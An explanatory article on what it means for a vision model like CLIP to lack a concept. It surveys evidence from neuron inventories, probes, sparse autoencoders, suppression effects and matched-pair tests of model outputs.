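# Absent concepts in vision models: what neural networks fail to represent and how such gaps are detected

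## What it means for a vision model to lack a concept

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image as input and computes a label, a caption, or a list of numbers for other programs to use. Researchers often ask which concepts a model has learned in training. A concept here is a property that a person can name or point to and that only some images have, such as "dog", "three objects" or "taken in San Francisco". Usage varies, as Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, but most authors count anything that natural language can describe. Asking which concepts a model lacks is harder, partly because "the model lacks X" can mean at least five different things.

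### The missing San Francisco neuron

In March 2021 OpenAI published a study of individual neurons in RN50x4, a version of its image-recognition system CLIP. The researchers used two tools. Feature visualisation adjusts an artificial image step by step until it excites a chosen neuron as much as possible. Dataset examples are the real images that excite the neuron most. The researchers could interpret most of the neurons. One responded to spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Others responded to particular regions of the world. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, these region neurons react to place names, local architecture, local fashion and the matching area of an unlabelled world map.

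The section "Absent concepts" describes an exception. The researchers had run their personal photographs through CLIP and noticed that it could often recognise a picture taken in San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood. They looked for a San Francisco neuron and found none. They also tried attribution, which traces an output back to the neurons that contributed to it, but it did not break San Francisco down into sensible parts such as "California" and "city". They believed that the model's activations still encoded the information, "either as a direction or as some other more complex manifold".

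CLIP behaves as if it has a concept that a search of its parts failed to find. To judge how strongly this failure suggests that the concept is absent, we need to know how CLIP gets from a photograph to an answer.

### From pixels to a matching score

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. The image encoder of RN50x4 takes in 288 by 288 pixels with three colour values each, about 249,000 numbers, and outputs 640 numbers after many layers of neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that image, and a layer's activations are the list of results from all its neurons. Activations change from image to image, but the weights are fixed after training and determine how the network processes any image.

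The 640 numbers at the end are the image's embedding. The text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length, so the image and caption can be compared.

Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 pairs and scores every image against every caption, which makes about a billion scores, only 32,768 of them for true pairs. It then adjusts the weights of both encoders so that true pairs score higher and false ones lower. A property matters in training only so far as it helps to distinguish the right caption from the others in the batch, since the model is given no list of concepts to learn. The name of a famous city presumably helps a good deal.

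The score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. For an image embedding u and a text embedding v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of its summed squares. A cosine of 1 means that the two embeddings point the same way.

A zero-shot test uses this score without further training. The tester writes a caption for each possible answer and picks the one that scores highest. Suppose embeddings had three numbers instead of 640, and the model embedded "a photo taken in San Francisco" as (4, 3, 0), "a photo taken in Seattle" as (3, 4, 0), and a photograph as (2, 1, 2). The caption embeddings have length 5 and the photograph's has length 3, so San Francisco scores (8 + 3 + 0) / 15 = 0.733, Seattle scores (6 + 4 + 0) / 15 = 0.667, and the test returns San Francisco.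 To get probabilities, CLIP multiplies the cosines by a learned factor, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100, and applies a softmax (it exponentiates each score and divides by the total). At a factor of 100, the small difference between the scores gives San Francisco a probability of about 99.9%.

Suppose a second photograph has the embedding (2, 1, −2). Both captions have a zero in third place, so its scores are the same as the first photograph's, even though the two embeddings differ in their third number. If that number were positive for pictures taken by day and negative for pictures taken at night, the embedding would encode the time of day, but a test with these two captions would never reveal it.

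### Directions, superposition and probes

OpenAI used "direction" to mean a weighted combination of neurons. A property may correspond to a bit more of neuron 12, a bit less of neuron 300, and so on for the other neurons, with no single neuron devoted to it. This seems to be the usual case. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) noted in the companion paper, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, that the vast majority of people these models recognise correspond to a combination of neurons rather than a dedicated one.

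Representing concepts as directions also lets a network store more concepts than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. Two neurons, for example, can represent three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart. The directions overlap, so each concept interferes a little with the others, but this does little harm if the concepts seldom occur together. At least one neuron then helps represent all three concepts, and neither neuron represents only one. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, connects this kind of packing with neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars.

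Researchers look for a concept that has no neuron of its own by training a probe, a classifier that takes the model's activations as input and learns from labelled examples to predict whether the concept is present. The model's own weights stay frozen during this training. A linear probe compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, so it can only separate them with a flat boundary. CLIP's zero-shot test has the same form. Radford and colleagues observe that the text encoder in effect generates the weights of a linear classifier from a description instead of from labelled examples.

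Zero-shot tests and linear classifiers can give very different results on the same network. Radford and colleagues built a test called Country211 from photographs taken in 211 countries, where random guessing scores about 0.5%. They trained two small CLIP models on different data. The models scored 5.2% and 5.3% in the zero-shot test, while linear classifiers trained on the same encoders scored 23.1% and 17.3%. The 23.1% may be inflated, because that model was trained on part of the photo collection from which the test was drawn. The activations held a good deal of information about place that matching images to country names did not recover.

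### Five claims in one phrase

With these parts in hand, "the model lacks X" splits into five claims:

1. No neuron stands for X, and no feature either. (A feature is an item in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large stock.)
2. The model's outputs do not respond to X. Change X in the image, leave the rest alone, and the scores stay where they were.
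3. No probe recovers X from the activations.
4. Two images that differ in X get identical activations.
5. Nothing in the weights would let the model compute X on any input.

The claim about the weights is the strongest. If the weights cannot register X on any input, then images that differ only in X always produce identical activations. If no connection bypasses the layer in question, the outputs are also identical, because the rest of the network receives the same input. A probe on that layer cannot distinguish the images either, because it receives the same activations for both.

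But this holds only for the images concerned. If one photograph of San Francisco and one of Seattle produce identical activations, every probe will get at least one of them wrong, but it could still be right about all the others. Even if the activations did not depend on X itself, a probe could do well on ordinary photographs, because X tends to occur with other features. For example, a probe could often identify San Francisco by its steep streets. Only tests on matched pairs of images that differ in X alone can rule this out.

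If every linear probe for X fails on a layer, then no single neuron there represents X, since such a neuron would itself be a linear probe with all the weight on one entry. If no function could recover X from the activations, the outputs could not track X either, because they are also a function of the activations. If only linear probes fail, the outputs still cannot track X when the layer is CLIP's final embedding (scaled to length 1), because the scoring there is linear. The outputs might still track X if the layer is an earlier one, because later layers may separate what a linear probe cannot.

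None of these inferences holds in reverse. In the three-number example, a probe can recover the time of day even though the scores don't depend on it. A neuron may represent X even if later layers discard its activation, and the outputs may depend on X when no single neuron represents it.

A failed probe does not show that a model lacks the information being tested. In *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) used CLIP to sort 9,085 street-view images into eight parts of Greater Los Angeles. The zero-shot test got 39.03% right, and a linear classifier on the frozen encoder got 38.52%. When training also changed the encoder's weights, accuracy rose to between 75.94% and 82.10%. The researchers warn that a low score from a frozen probe does not imply that CLIP lacks regional information.

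Judging by the paper's own figures, the probe may have been at fault. Merely rescaling and shifting the caption scores, which is also a linear readout, reached 41.45%, so the trained classifier had apparently not found even the best linear boundary. But the jump to 82% doesn't prove that the model already had the knowledge, because training on Los Angeles photographs may have added it. Some of the gain may also be memory of particular street corners, since 55.39% of the test images shared a location with a training image.

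### What the San Francisco case amounts to

Of the five claims, only the one about neurons holds for San Francisco. If CLIP's scores pick out San Francisco photographs, its outputs respond to the concept, its activations for those photographs must differ from its activations for others, and its weights must be able to produce the difference. The caption "a photo taken in San Francisco" also works as a linear probe. One success is enough to refute the claim about the weights, but failures on particular images cannot establish it, however many there are.

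The evidence for the success itself is thin. OpenAI offered it as an anecdote, with no count of hits and misses, and cited geolocation results from Radford and colleagues that it generously described as very precise. On a standard test of photographs with known coordinates, CLIP placed 13.9% within 1 km of the right spot and 32.9% within 25 km, so about two thirds missed by more than the rough size of a city. The best specialised system in the comparison scored 16.9% and 43.0%. For each photograph, the researchers copied the coordinates of the image with the nearest embedding among a million reference images, so the test was not zero-shot. It provides evidence about what the embedding holds, but little about how CLIP responds to the words "San Francisco". The figures also come from Radford and colleagues' best model, a vision transformer, whereas OpenAI searched for neurons in RN50x4, which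 has a different architecture.

Later work makes OpenAI's guess about a direction more plausible. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) split the embedding of a CLIP vision transformer into the contributions of its attention heads (components that gather information from across the image). They then looked for captions whose directions best describe what each head adds. Several heads specialised in locations. For one image, the strongest direction in such a head was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the Eiffel Tower was the part of the image that contributed to it. The network and training data differ from RN50x4's, so this result doesn't show that RN50x4 has a direction for San Francisco, but it does show that a CLIP model can represent places as directions, as OpenAI suspected.

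Räz distinguishes a concept's extension, the set of things that fall under it, from its meaning, which includes its relations to other concepts. If CLIP sorts San Francisco photographs correctly, it has some grasp of the concept's extension, but exactly what it has learned is unclear, because it might be relying on bridges and hills or reading shop signs. Räz gives the example of a network that responds to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where a person sees an aeroplane.

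Lacking a concept is different from having a neuron that signals that something is missing from the picture. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) call the latter an encoded absence in *What is Missing?*. For example, a neuron that helps to identify an Irish setter may be more active when no spaniel's snout is in view. A network can only do that if it detects spaniels' snouts, so an encoded absence is evidence that the model has the concept.

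### Where researchers disagree

Researchers use three standards to decide whether a model lacks a concept. Some count the concept as absent if no neuron or feature represents it. Others count it as absent if it has no effect on the model's outputs. A third group counts it as present if a probe can recover it, regardless of the outputs, provided the probe did not learn the task by itself.

Definitions of a missing concept differ most visibly when applied to CLIP's known failures. CLIP often confuses a red cube beside a blue sphere with a blue cube beside a red sphere, and researchers dispute whether its embeddings lack the information or its scoring fails to use it. People who agree that a gap is real may still disagree about its origin, which could be the training data or the geometry of a space in which every comparison is reduced to one cosine. For the two strongest claims, about identical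 activations and about the weights, it is unclear how much testing some inputs can establish about every possible input.

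## Absent if no neuron or feature stands for it

If a concept is absent whenever no neuron or feature stands for it, then CLIP lacks the concept of San Francisco, however well it sorts photographs of the city. There are good reasons to judge a model by its neurons and features, even though this conclusion sounds odd.

An inventory identifies which parts of a model respond to a concept, whereas a failed test of the model's outputs doesn't show which part is responsible. If a neuron responds to snouts, a researcher can switch it off, or activate it with an altered image, and see what changes. Researchers can also read a single neuron without training anything, so its response to snouts must have come from the model's own training. A probe, by contrast, may succeed because it learned the concept from its labelled examples. Because any network can process the same images, researchers can also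 compare the inventories of two models, or of one model before and after further training.

These advantages hold even if the inventory is incomplete. The claim that a concept is absent needs a complete one.

### Matching neurons to labelled pixels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, devised the first automatic method for naming the neurons of a vision network. They worked with convolutional networks, in which a neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image. Its activation on one image is therefore a small map of where it responds and how strongly. (This literature also calls such a neuron a unit, a filter or a channel.) Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, restate the procedure compactly:

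1. Take images in which people have marked, pixel by pixel, where each concept appears. The marked pixels for concept c in image x form a mask L_c(x). Bau and colleagues built a collection of this kind and called it Broden.
2. Run every image through the network and enlarge each neuron's map to the size of the masks.
3. For each neuron k, find the value that only the top 0.5% of its activations exceed, across all images. The pixels above this threshold form the neuron's own mask, M_k(x).
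4. Count the pixels that lie in both masks, over all images, and divide by the number that lie in at least one of them:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

5. If this score, the intersection over union, exceeds 0.04, count neuron k as a detector for c.

The inventory is the list of different concepts that have at least one detector.

A cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. Suppose the images contain a million pixels, of which 20,000 show dogs. A neuron's mask always covers the 0.5% of pixels where it responds most strongly, which here is 5,000 pixels. If 1,000 of those fall on dogs, the score is 1,000 / 24,000 = 0.042, and the neuron counts as a dog detector, even though 80% of its mask falls on something else and it misses 95% of the dog pixels. Many detectors score higher. On their project page, Bau and colleagues show ten neurons from one layer, with scores between 0.087 and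 0.293, for concepts that include dogs, trains and houses.

The same arithmetic excludes some concepts because of their size. If a concept covers more than 12.5% of all pixels, no neuron can qualify, because even a mask that falls entirely inside the concept scores less than 5,000 / 125,000 = 0.04. A neuron that responded only to sky could therefore go unlisted because the photographs contain too much sky. A concept that covers fewer than 200 of the million pixels also fails, even if the neuron's mask covers all of them.

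Bau and colleagues also tested whether single neurons match human concepts more often than other axes do. The neurons of a layer are only one possible set of axes for describing its activations. A random rotation gives another set, in which each axis is a weighted mixture of neurons. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the work, concluded that neurons are significantly more interpretable than these random axes. The researchers then investigated the causal role of units in a 2020 paper. Neurons are therefore a sensible place to look for concepts, but most concepts could still have no neuron even if neurons match far more of them than random axes do.

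### Larger vocabularies and counts across models

Network Dissection can only find concepts that somebody has marked on images. Oikarinen and Weng removed this restriction by using CLIP to do the labelling. Their method, CLIP-Dissect, takes any collection of images and any list of words, by default the 20,000 most common in English, and uses CLIP to score every image against every word. It then records a neuron's average activation on each image and labels the neuron with the word whose scores best match those activations. The measure of agreement gives most weight to the images that activate the neuron strongly, because plain cosine similarity worked poorly. The method can label every neuron in five layers of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, in four minutes.

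Methods for naming neurons can be checked on the last layer of a classifier, where each neuron stands for a known class. Oikarinen and Weng did this with a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, using the 267 output neurons whose class name also occurs in Broden. Network Dissection gave exactly the right name to 43.82% of them, and CLIP-Dissect to 58.05%. The scoring treats near-synonyms as errors, so these figures somewhat understate the methods' accuracy. But output neurons should be the easiest case, since training forces each of them to stand for one concept.

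A search that often misses concepts gives only weak evidence that a concept is absent. Suppose a search misses 42% of the concepts a model has and never reports one it lacks. If a concept had a 50% chance of being present before the search, it still has about a 30% chance after the search fails to find it. If the search also sometimes reports concepts the model lacks, failing to find one is even weaker evidence of absence.

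The list of words matters as much as the method, and a concept can be missing from an inventory simply because nobody put its name on the list. Oikarinen and Weng studied the output neurons of a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They measured how close in meaning the word chosen for each neuron was to the true class name, with 1 for a perfect match. Network Dissection scored 0.30, while CLIP-Dissect scored 0.42 with a list of 3,000 words, 0.53 with 20,000 and 0.97 when the list consisted of the class names themselves.

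CLIP-Dissect also inherits CLIP's weaknesses. CLIP often confuses which colour belongs to which shape, so the column for "red cube beside a blue sphere" is little help in finding a neuron that gets such pairings right, even if the network being studied has one.

In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) compared concept counts across models without requiring each concept to have its own neuron. They examined the last layer of CLIP image encoders before and after further training on ImageNet (fine-tuning), and of networks with the same architectures trained only on ImageNet labels. To choose which directions to test, they applied singular value decomposition to the weights that turn the last layer's activations into class scores. This method breaks the weights into separate directions and ranks them by their effect on the scores.

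They tested each direction against the 1,197 concepts in Broden, a dataset of 63,305 images. For each concept, they took equal numbers of images with and without it and ranked the images by how far their activations extended along the direction. They counted the concept as encoded if the ranking's average precision was at least 0.9. A perfect ranking, with every image of the concept at the top, has an average precision of 1, and a random one about 0.5.

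CLIP encoders as trained represented more concepts than the supervised networks. For OpenAI's CLIP models, the three versions of each architecture had 237 to 516 concepts in common, and a further 77 to 105 appeared only in CLIP as trained. The pattern also held at cut-offs of 0.8, 0.85 and 0.95.

The captions seem to explain why CLIP models encode more concepts than supervised networks. CLIP models trained on ImageNet images with their original titles, or with titles and descriptions, also encoded many concepts, although their images were no more varied than those of the supervised networks. When the text also included the images' tags, the models encoded barely more concepts than a supervised ResNet-50. Crabbé and colleagues suggest that tags make the text less diverse.

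An inventory is most useful for this kind of comparison. The researchers' description of the extra concepts as "unknown to fine-tuned and supervised models" is harder to accept, because their test covers only the directions that the decomposition returns. It would miss a concept that lies between two of those directions or in a part of the activations that the class scores ignore, and a network trained on 1,000 classes may well hold concepts that its class scores don't use. The models also averaged between 3 and 16 concepts per direction, so the directions were far from pure.

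### Concepts spread over many neurons

A neuron-by-neuron search can miss a concept that a network represents. Suppose two neurons have activations of 0.7 and 0.7 on images of zebras, 1 and 0 on images of fences, and 0 and 1 on images of horses. If fences fill the top 0.5% of the first neuron's activations and horses fill the top 0.5% of the second's, neither neuron's mask will cover a zebra, and Network Dissection will list no zebra detector. But the sum of the two activations is 1.4 for zebras and 1 for fences and horses, so the network separates zebras from both without error.

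In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) investigated how common this is. For each concept, they learned a weight for every filter in the layer and compared the weighted combination of maps with the concept's mask, instead of choosing the single best filter. They found that most concepts need several filters and that many filters help to encode several concepts. They also tried a version limited to a few filters per concept and recommended 16 for objects, according to *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023), which uses both versions as baselines.

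Learning weights from labelled images makes Net2Vec a kind of probe, however, and gives up one of the inventory's main attractions. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, looks for directions without any labels. It takes a layer's activations x and computes a long list of feature activations f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, often several times as many as there are neurons. It then rebuilds x as a sum of fixed directions:

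x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

Here d₁ to dₘ are the items of the dictionary, and b is a constant. In a common version, training adjusts the dictionary, and the weights that compute the features, to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + … + fₘ(x)).

The first term of the SAE's training loss penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises every active feature, which favours reconstructing each image's activations from only a few features. If the model's activations are sums of a few concept directions at a time, the features that minimise the loss should match those directions. A person then names a feature after looking at the images that activate it.

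In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues described a family of neurons in the convolutional network InceptionV1, each of which responds to curves of a particular orientation. They found no neuron for some orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained an SAE on the part of the layer where these neurons are concentrated, with eight times as many features as neurons, and tested the features on artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some features closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to curves in several of the missing orientations. The network therefore represented those curves even though it had no individual neurons for them.

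The SAE also separated concepts that share a neuron. One neuron in the same layer responds to curves in two very different orientations. Gorton's SAE split it mainly into one feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton trained more SAEs with a larger penalty on active features, the mixed feature weakened and the other two grew stronger, which suggests that the mixture came from the SAE.

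Gorton calls the study a very early report and gives examples without a systematic count. The study relies on images and artificial curves, and does not test whether later layers use the new features. InceptionV1 splits its layers into parallel branches, and Gorton trained each SAE for this layer on one branch, expecting most features to stay within a branch. Later experiments showed that many features probably extend over several branches, so an SAE trained on only one leaves some features hidden.

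The pattern also appears in DINOv2, a newer vision transformer trained on images without labels. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted a dictionary of 32,000 items from the network and measured how strongly each item concentrates on a few neurons. The items were far less concentrated than they would be if each corresponded to a single neuron.

### Concepts that act by suppression

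Network Dissection looks at the images on which a neuron is most active, and CLIP-Dissect gives them most weight. A concept can also do its work by making a neuron less active, which is the encoded absence mentioned earlier. Hesse and colleagues define it by an intervention. Take an image x and let C be 1 if the concept is in the image and 0 if it is not, with everything else unchanged. Neuron j encodes the absence of the concept in that context if

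fⱼ([x, C = 1]) < fⱼ([x, C = 0]).

A neuron that signals a concept's absence needs both a negative weight from something that detects the concept and a source of positive activation for the concept to suppress. That activation can come from another concept or from a constant. Hesse and colleagues trained a tiny network to decide whether an image of scattered coloured pixels contained a green one. Its "no green" output learned a positive weight from a channel that responded to red and blue and a negative weight from a channel that responded to green. The image patches that most excite this output show red and blue pixels, so they don't reveal that it also depends on green.

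To find concepts that suppress a neuron in larger networks, the researchers slide a window of 48 by 48 pixels across the images in steps of 16 pixels and keep the patches that activate the neuron least. In networks that replace negative values with zero, they have to read the activation before the replacement, because afterwards a suppressed neuron looks the same as one that has nothing to respond to.

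They then tested whether these patches suppress neurons in other images. For every neuron in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activate it most and pasted a patch into a random corner of each. They used random patches as a control, because any pasted square makes an image look unnatural. The table gives the average activations for two convolutional networks (VGG19 and ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16).

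| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In VGG19, a random patch lowers the average activation by 0.30, and a least activating patch lowers it by 2.04. When the patches are 64 by 64 pixels, the average falls to 2.41 with random patches and −0.38 with least activating ones. The effect varies widely between neurons, and the standard deviation for VGG19 is above 1 in every condition. The effect also varies with depth; in ResNet-50 it is strong in the first and last blocks of layers and much weaker in between.

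The evidence for the vision transformer is weaker. The least activating patches lower its average activation by 0.10, compared with 0.04 for random patches. The single vector that normally summarises the image barely changed when patches were pasted in, so the researchers instead measured the lowest activation at any position in the image.

A person also has to work out which concept in a suppressing patch reduces the neuron's activity. The patches make sense for the three neurons that Hesse and colleagues illustrate. For example, a neuron that matters for recognising Border Collies is least active on patches of Leonbergers, another breed of dog. The researchers report the same pattern across many neurons but did not count how often it occurs.

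An earlier extension of Network Dissection by Mu and Andreas describes neurons with logical formulas that can include "not", but these formulas don't reliably capture these cases. A "not" means that the neuron's strongest responses lie outside the concept's mask, which can be true of a concept that has no effect on the neuron. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches of the negated concepts, VGG19's average was 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random patches on the same neurons.

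Suppression can also affect a model's decisions. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign case included a colourful patch. They then applied a standard correction, which penalises the model during training for using the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign. When they added patches to malignant cases, the corrected model classified only 17% of them correctly, because it still treated a missing patch as evidence of malignancy. Penalising both uses raised the figure to 43%. On images without patches, average accuracy rose from 77% to 81%, matching a model trained on unbiased data. A search for what excites the "malignant" output would have missed the colourful patch, because the patch suppressed that output.

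In the simplest construction, a neuron in the layer below detects the concept and sends the suppressing signal, so a search of that layer would find that neuron. Suppression therefore mainly hides concepts from inventories that cover only one layer or look only at high activations. A thorough search could cover every layer and both high and low activations, but it would still have to account for signals that come from a combination of neurons.

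Fel and colleagues trained a classifier on DINOv2's activations and found that, for many classes, the most useful features included some that respond everywhere except on the object. These features stop responding when the object is removed from the image, so they are not just detecting background. Fel and colleagues interpret them as a learned form of negation, roughly "the object is elsewhere", but allow that they may just spread evidence about the object over its surroundings. In either case, the features depend on the object but have close to zero overlap with its mask, so Network Dissection would not match them to it.

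### What a learned dictionary leaves out

An SAE looks for combinations of neurons, so it can find concepts that a neuron-by-neuron search misses. But its dictionary may also be incomplete, because it is trained to reconstruct activations, not to list concepts. Leaving out a concept increases the SAE's average squared reconstruction error by roughly the concept's frequency times the square of its contribution to the activations. Suppose a common texture appears in one image in ten and contributes a vector of length 1, while a rare bird appears in one image in 10,000 and contributes a vector of length 2. Omitting the texture adds 0.1 to the error and omitting the bird adds 0.0004, so an SAE with limited space will include the texture and leave out the bird, even though the model may recognise the bird reliably.

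The reconstruction error indicates how much of the model's activations the dictionary fails to capture. The 32,000 items in Fel and colleagues' dictionary account for just over 88% of the variation in DINOv2's activations. The rest may be noise or may include concepts that no item represents.

An SAE can also break up a concept. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) used a new method to train dictionaries of two sizes on CLIP activations. The smaller dictionary had an item for golden retrievers. The larger one had six corresponding items with similar directions, for features such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. Two conventional types of SAE kept nearly the same retriever item at both sizes. Whether a dictionary has one item for "golden retriever" therefore depends on its size and training method, which are the researcher's choices and not facts about CLIP.

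Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs with identical settings and data can learn substantially different dictionaries if they start from different random numbers. A researcher who trains only one SAE might therefore declare a concept absent when another run would have found a feature for it.

Choi and colleagues examined the problem with artificial data built from known directions. They made a dictionary of random directions in a 768-dimensional space, generated each activation by adding about 60 of them together, and trained several kinds of SAE on the results. They then paired each true direction with a learned one and computed the cosine between them. For TopK, a common type of SAE that allows a fixed number of active features, the average cosine was 0.98 with about 3,000 true directions, 0.81 with 6,000, 0.23 with 9,000 and 0.18 with 12,000. Randomly chosen directions would reach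 roughly 0.14 in the last case, so the SAE recovered almost nothing, although all 12,000 directions were present in the data.

In that comparison, every direction occurred equally often. Recovery got worse when some directions were much rarer than others, as some concepts are in real photographs. Choi and colleagues caution that nobody knows which of their artificial settings is most like the activations of a real model.

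Part of the disagreement between runs may come from the shape of the concepts. An SAE is designed on the assumption that a concept is a direction, which can be more or less active. But a model may lay out the values of a continuous concept along a curve. The orientations of a line, for example, form a circle. Suppose a model represents them as a circle in a plane, and an SAE learns three items that point to 0, 120 and 240 degrees on it. The SAE can rebuild the point at 60 degrees exactly by adding the items for 0 and 120. No item stands for 60 degrees, though the model represents that value as precisely as any other. Another run might learn items at 60, 180 and 300 degrees and rebuild the circle equally well. The two dictionaries describe the same circle, but the closest items between them have a cosine of only 0.5.

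Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that this accounts for much of the instability (a manifold is a smooth curve or surface of this kind). They trained five types of SAE on a language model, Llama 3.1-8B, and studied concepts such as colours, temperatures, years and days of the week. A few items could in principle span a whole curve, but the SAEs used many more than its dimensions required, and each item covered a stretch of it. Some of the items for years responded to the last digit, so they became active at every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade.

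On this account, if the reconstruction is good, the SAE still captures the concept's curve, but only in a group of items taken together. Bhalla and colleagues recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias by analysing which items tend to be active together and which exclude one another. They regard this as a workaround, because many items respond to several unrelated things and blur the groups.

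Their experiments did not include a vision model. Fel and colleagues studied one, DINOv2, and found signs that its concepts are not simply independent directions. The concepts overlap more than such a scheme predicts, and those that serve the same task cluster together. As a working hypothesis, they propose that the model represents a concept by closeness to landmarks, such as a typical rabbit among animals or brown among colours.

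### How far better dictionaries narrow the gap

A defender of inventories can reply that these are shortcomings of current tools, and that larger and more stable dictionaries will remove them. Choi and colleagues provide the best evidence for this reply. A standard SAE computes its features in one quick step, whereas their method searches separately for the combination of dictionary items that best reconstructs each activation, and only then updates the dictionary. It also penalises items that are active together and point in nearly the same direction, so the dictionary doesn't fill up with duplicates.

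On the artificial data, the method recovered the true directions almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including those in which other SAEs failed. The improvement was smaller on real models. The cosine between matching items from different runs averaged 0.84 across two vision models and two language models, which is 17.6% higher than the average of six existing types of SAE but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. On a second measure, whether matching items are active on the same inputs to the same degree, the method beat the best existing type by 13.3%.

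The gain is clearer in the number of items that recur across training runs. In the largest CLIP dictionary, roughly 9,000 of about 12,300 items had close counterparts in other runs (a cosine above 0.7), compared with 4,000 for a standard SAE of the same size. As the dictionary grew, the new method kept adding reproducible items, while most other methods slowed down or stopped, particularly on vision models. Some of the additional items divide a broad concept more finely. For example, a standard SAE had one item for beer-related objects, while the new dictionary had separate items for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses.

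Making dictionary items more reproducible did not make familiar concepts much easier to find. Choi and colleagues tested how well the most useful one or five items could identify the classes in six image collections. On the CLIP dictionary, their method scored 0.52 with one item and 0.55 with five, while the best existing SAE scored 0.49 and 0.57. They used fairly small models because comparing several methods across many dictionary sizes, sparsity levels and random starts takes a lot of computation. They do not claim that the gains carry over to models with billions of parameters.

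Stability is different from completeness, because a method could overlook the same rare concept in every run. In the artificial data, dictionaries that agreed more between runs also recovered more of the true directions, with a correlation of 0.90. Supporting a claim of absence, however, requires knowing how many of a model's concepts have no item in the dictionary. Nobody can yet calculate that number for a real network, because it would take a complete list of the model's concepts to compare the dictionary with.

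## Absent if the model's outputs ignore it

If changing one concept in the input never changes a model's output, that concept makes no difference to anything the model does. Testing for this does not require a complete list of the model's concepts.

If a concept doesn't affect a model's outputs, the model is no more useful to its users than if it lacked the concept. For example, a neuron that distinguishes left-facing from right-facing dogs doesn't help someone using a photo-search tool if the tool ranks both alike whatever the user types. Testing outputs also requires no theory of how networks store concepts, since the result is the same whether the model uses a neuron, a direction or a curve. The test works on commercial systems whose neurons outsiders cannot inspect. People can take it too, which is a check on whether the questions are fair.

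The hard part is changing one concept and nothing else.

### Matched comparisons

CLIP's scores for bird parts show why the comparison has to be close. Concept bottleneck models are classifiers that score an image for a list of named concepts, then predict its class from those scores. Many of them take the scores from CLIP, which only makes sense if a high score means that the concept is in the picture. In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) checked this with three groups of images: a class with a part that usually goes with it, the same class without the part, and a different class that never has it.

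On bird photographs, CLIP's average score for the part was 15.58 in the first group, 15.61 in the second, where the part is missing, and 12.73 in the third. The images without the part outscored the images with it in 50% of comparisons, as expected if the score ignored the part. The figure was 40% for photographs of monuments and for ImageNet. CLIP's score seems to depend mostly on whether the picture shows the kind of thing that normally has the part. A tester who compared only the first and third groups of bird photographs would miss this and conclude that CLIP detects the part.

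A minimal pair allows an even tighter comparison because its two inputs differ in a single concept. Researchers often build such pairs by editing captions. In some items of Yuksekgonul and colleagues' 2023 ARO benchmark, the model must match an image to one of two captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Random guessing scores 50%. In other items, the model must pick the original caption from a set that also includes four scrambled versions, so guessing scores 20%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues concluded that CLIP and similar models often treat a caption as an unordered bag of words.

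*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud et al., 2025) introduced NegBench, which tests whether a model's outputs depend on "no" and "not". Each multiple-choice question offers four captions that describe some objects as present and others as absent. Random guessing would score 25%, and the models often did no better.

A model could reject an edited caption such as "the grass is eating the horse" because the sentence is odd, without using the image. Passing such a test is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model's outputs reflect the concept, although failing is still evidence that they ignore it.

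Counting and colour can be tested with ordinary sentences. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports zero-shot results on CLEVR, a set of computer-rendered scenes that each contain three to ten simple objects. Random guessing would get the number of objects right 12.5% of the time. Three of OpenAI's CLIP models scored between 19.4% and 21.2%, so their outputs carry very little information about number. CLIP does better on colour and usually picks the right colour name for artificial coloured images, though it seldom answers white, grey or black. If a colour word is printed on the image, CLIP tends to answer with that word instead of the colour shown.

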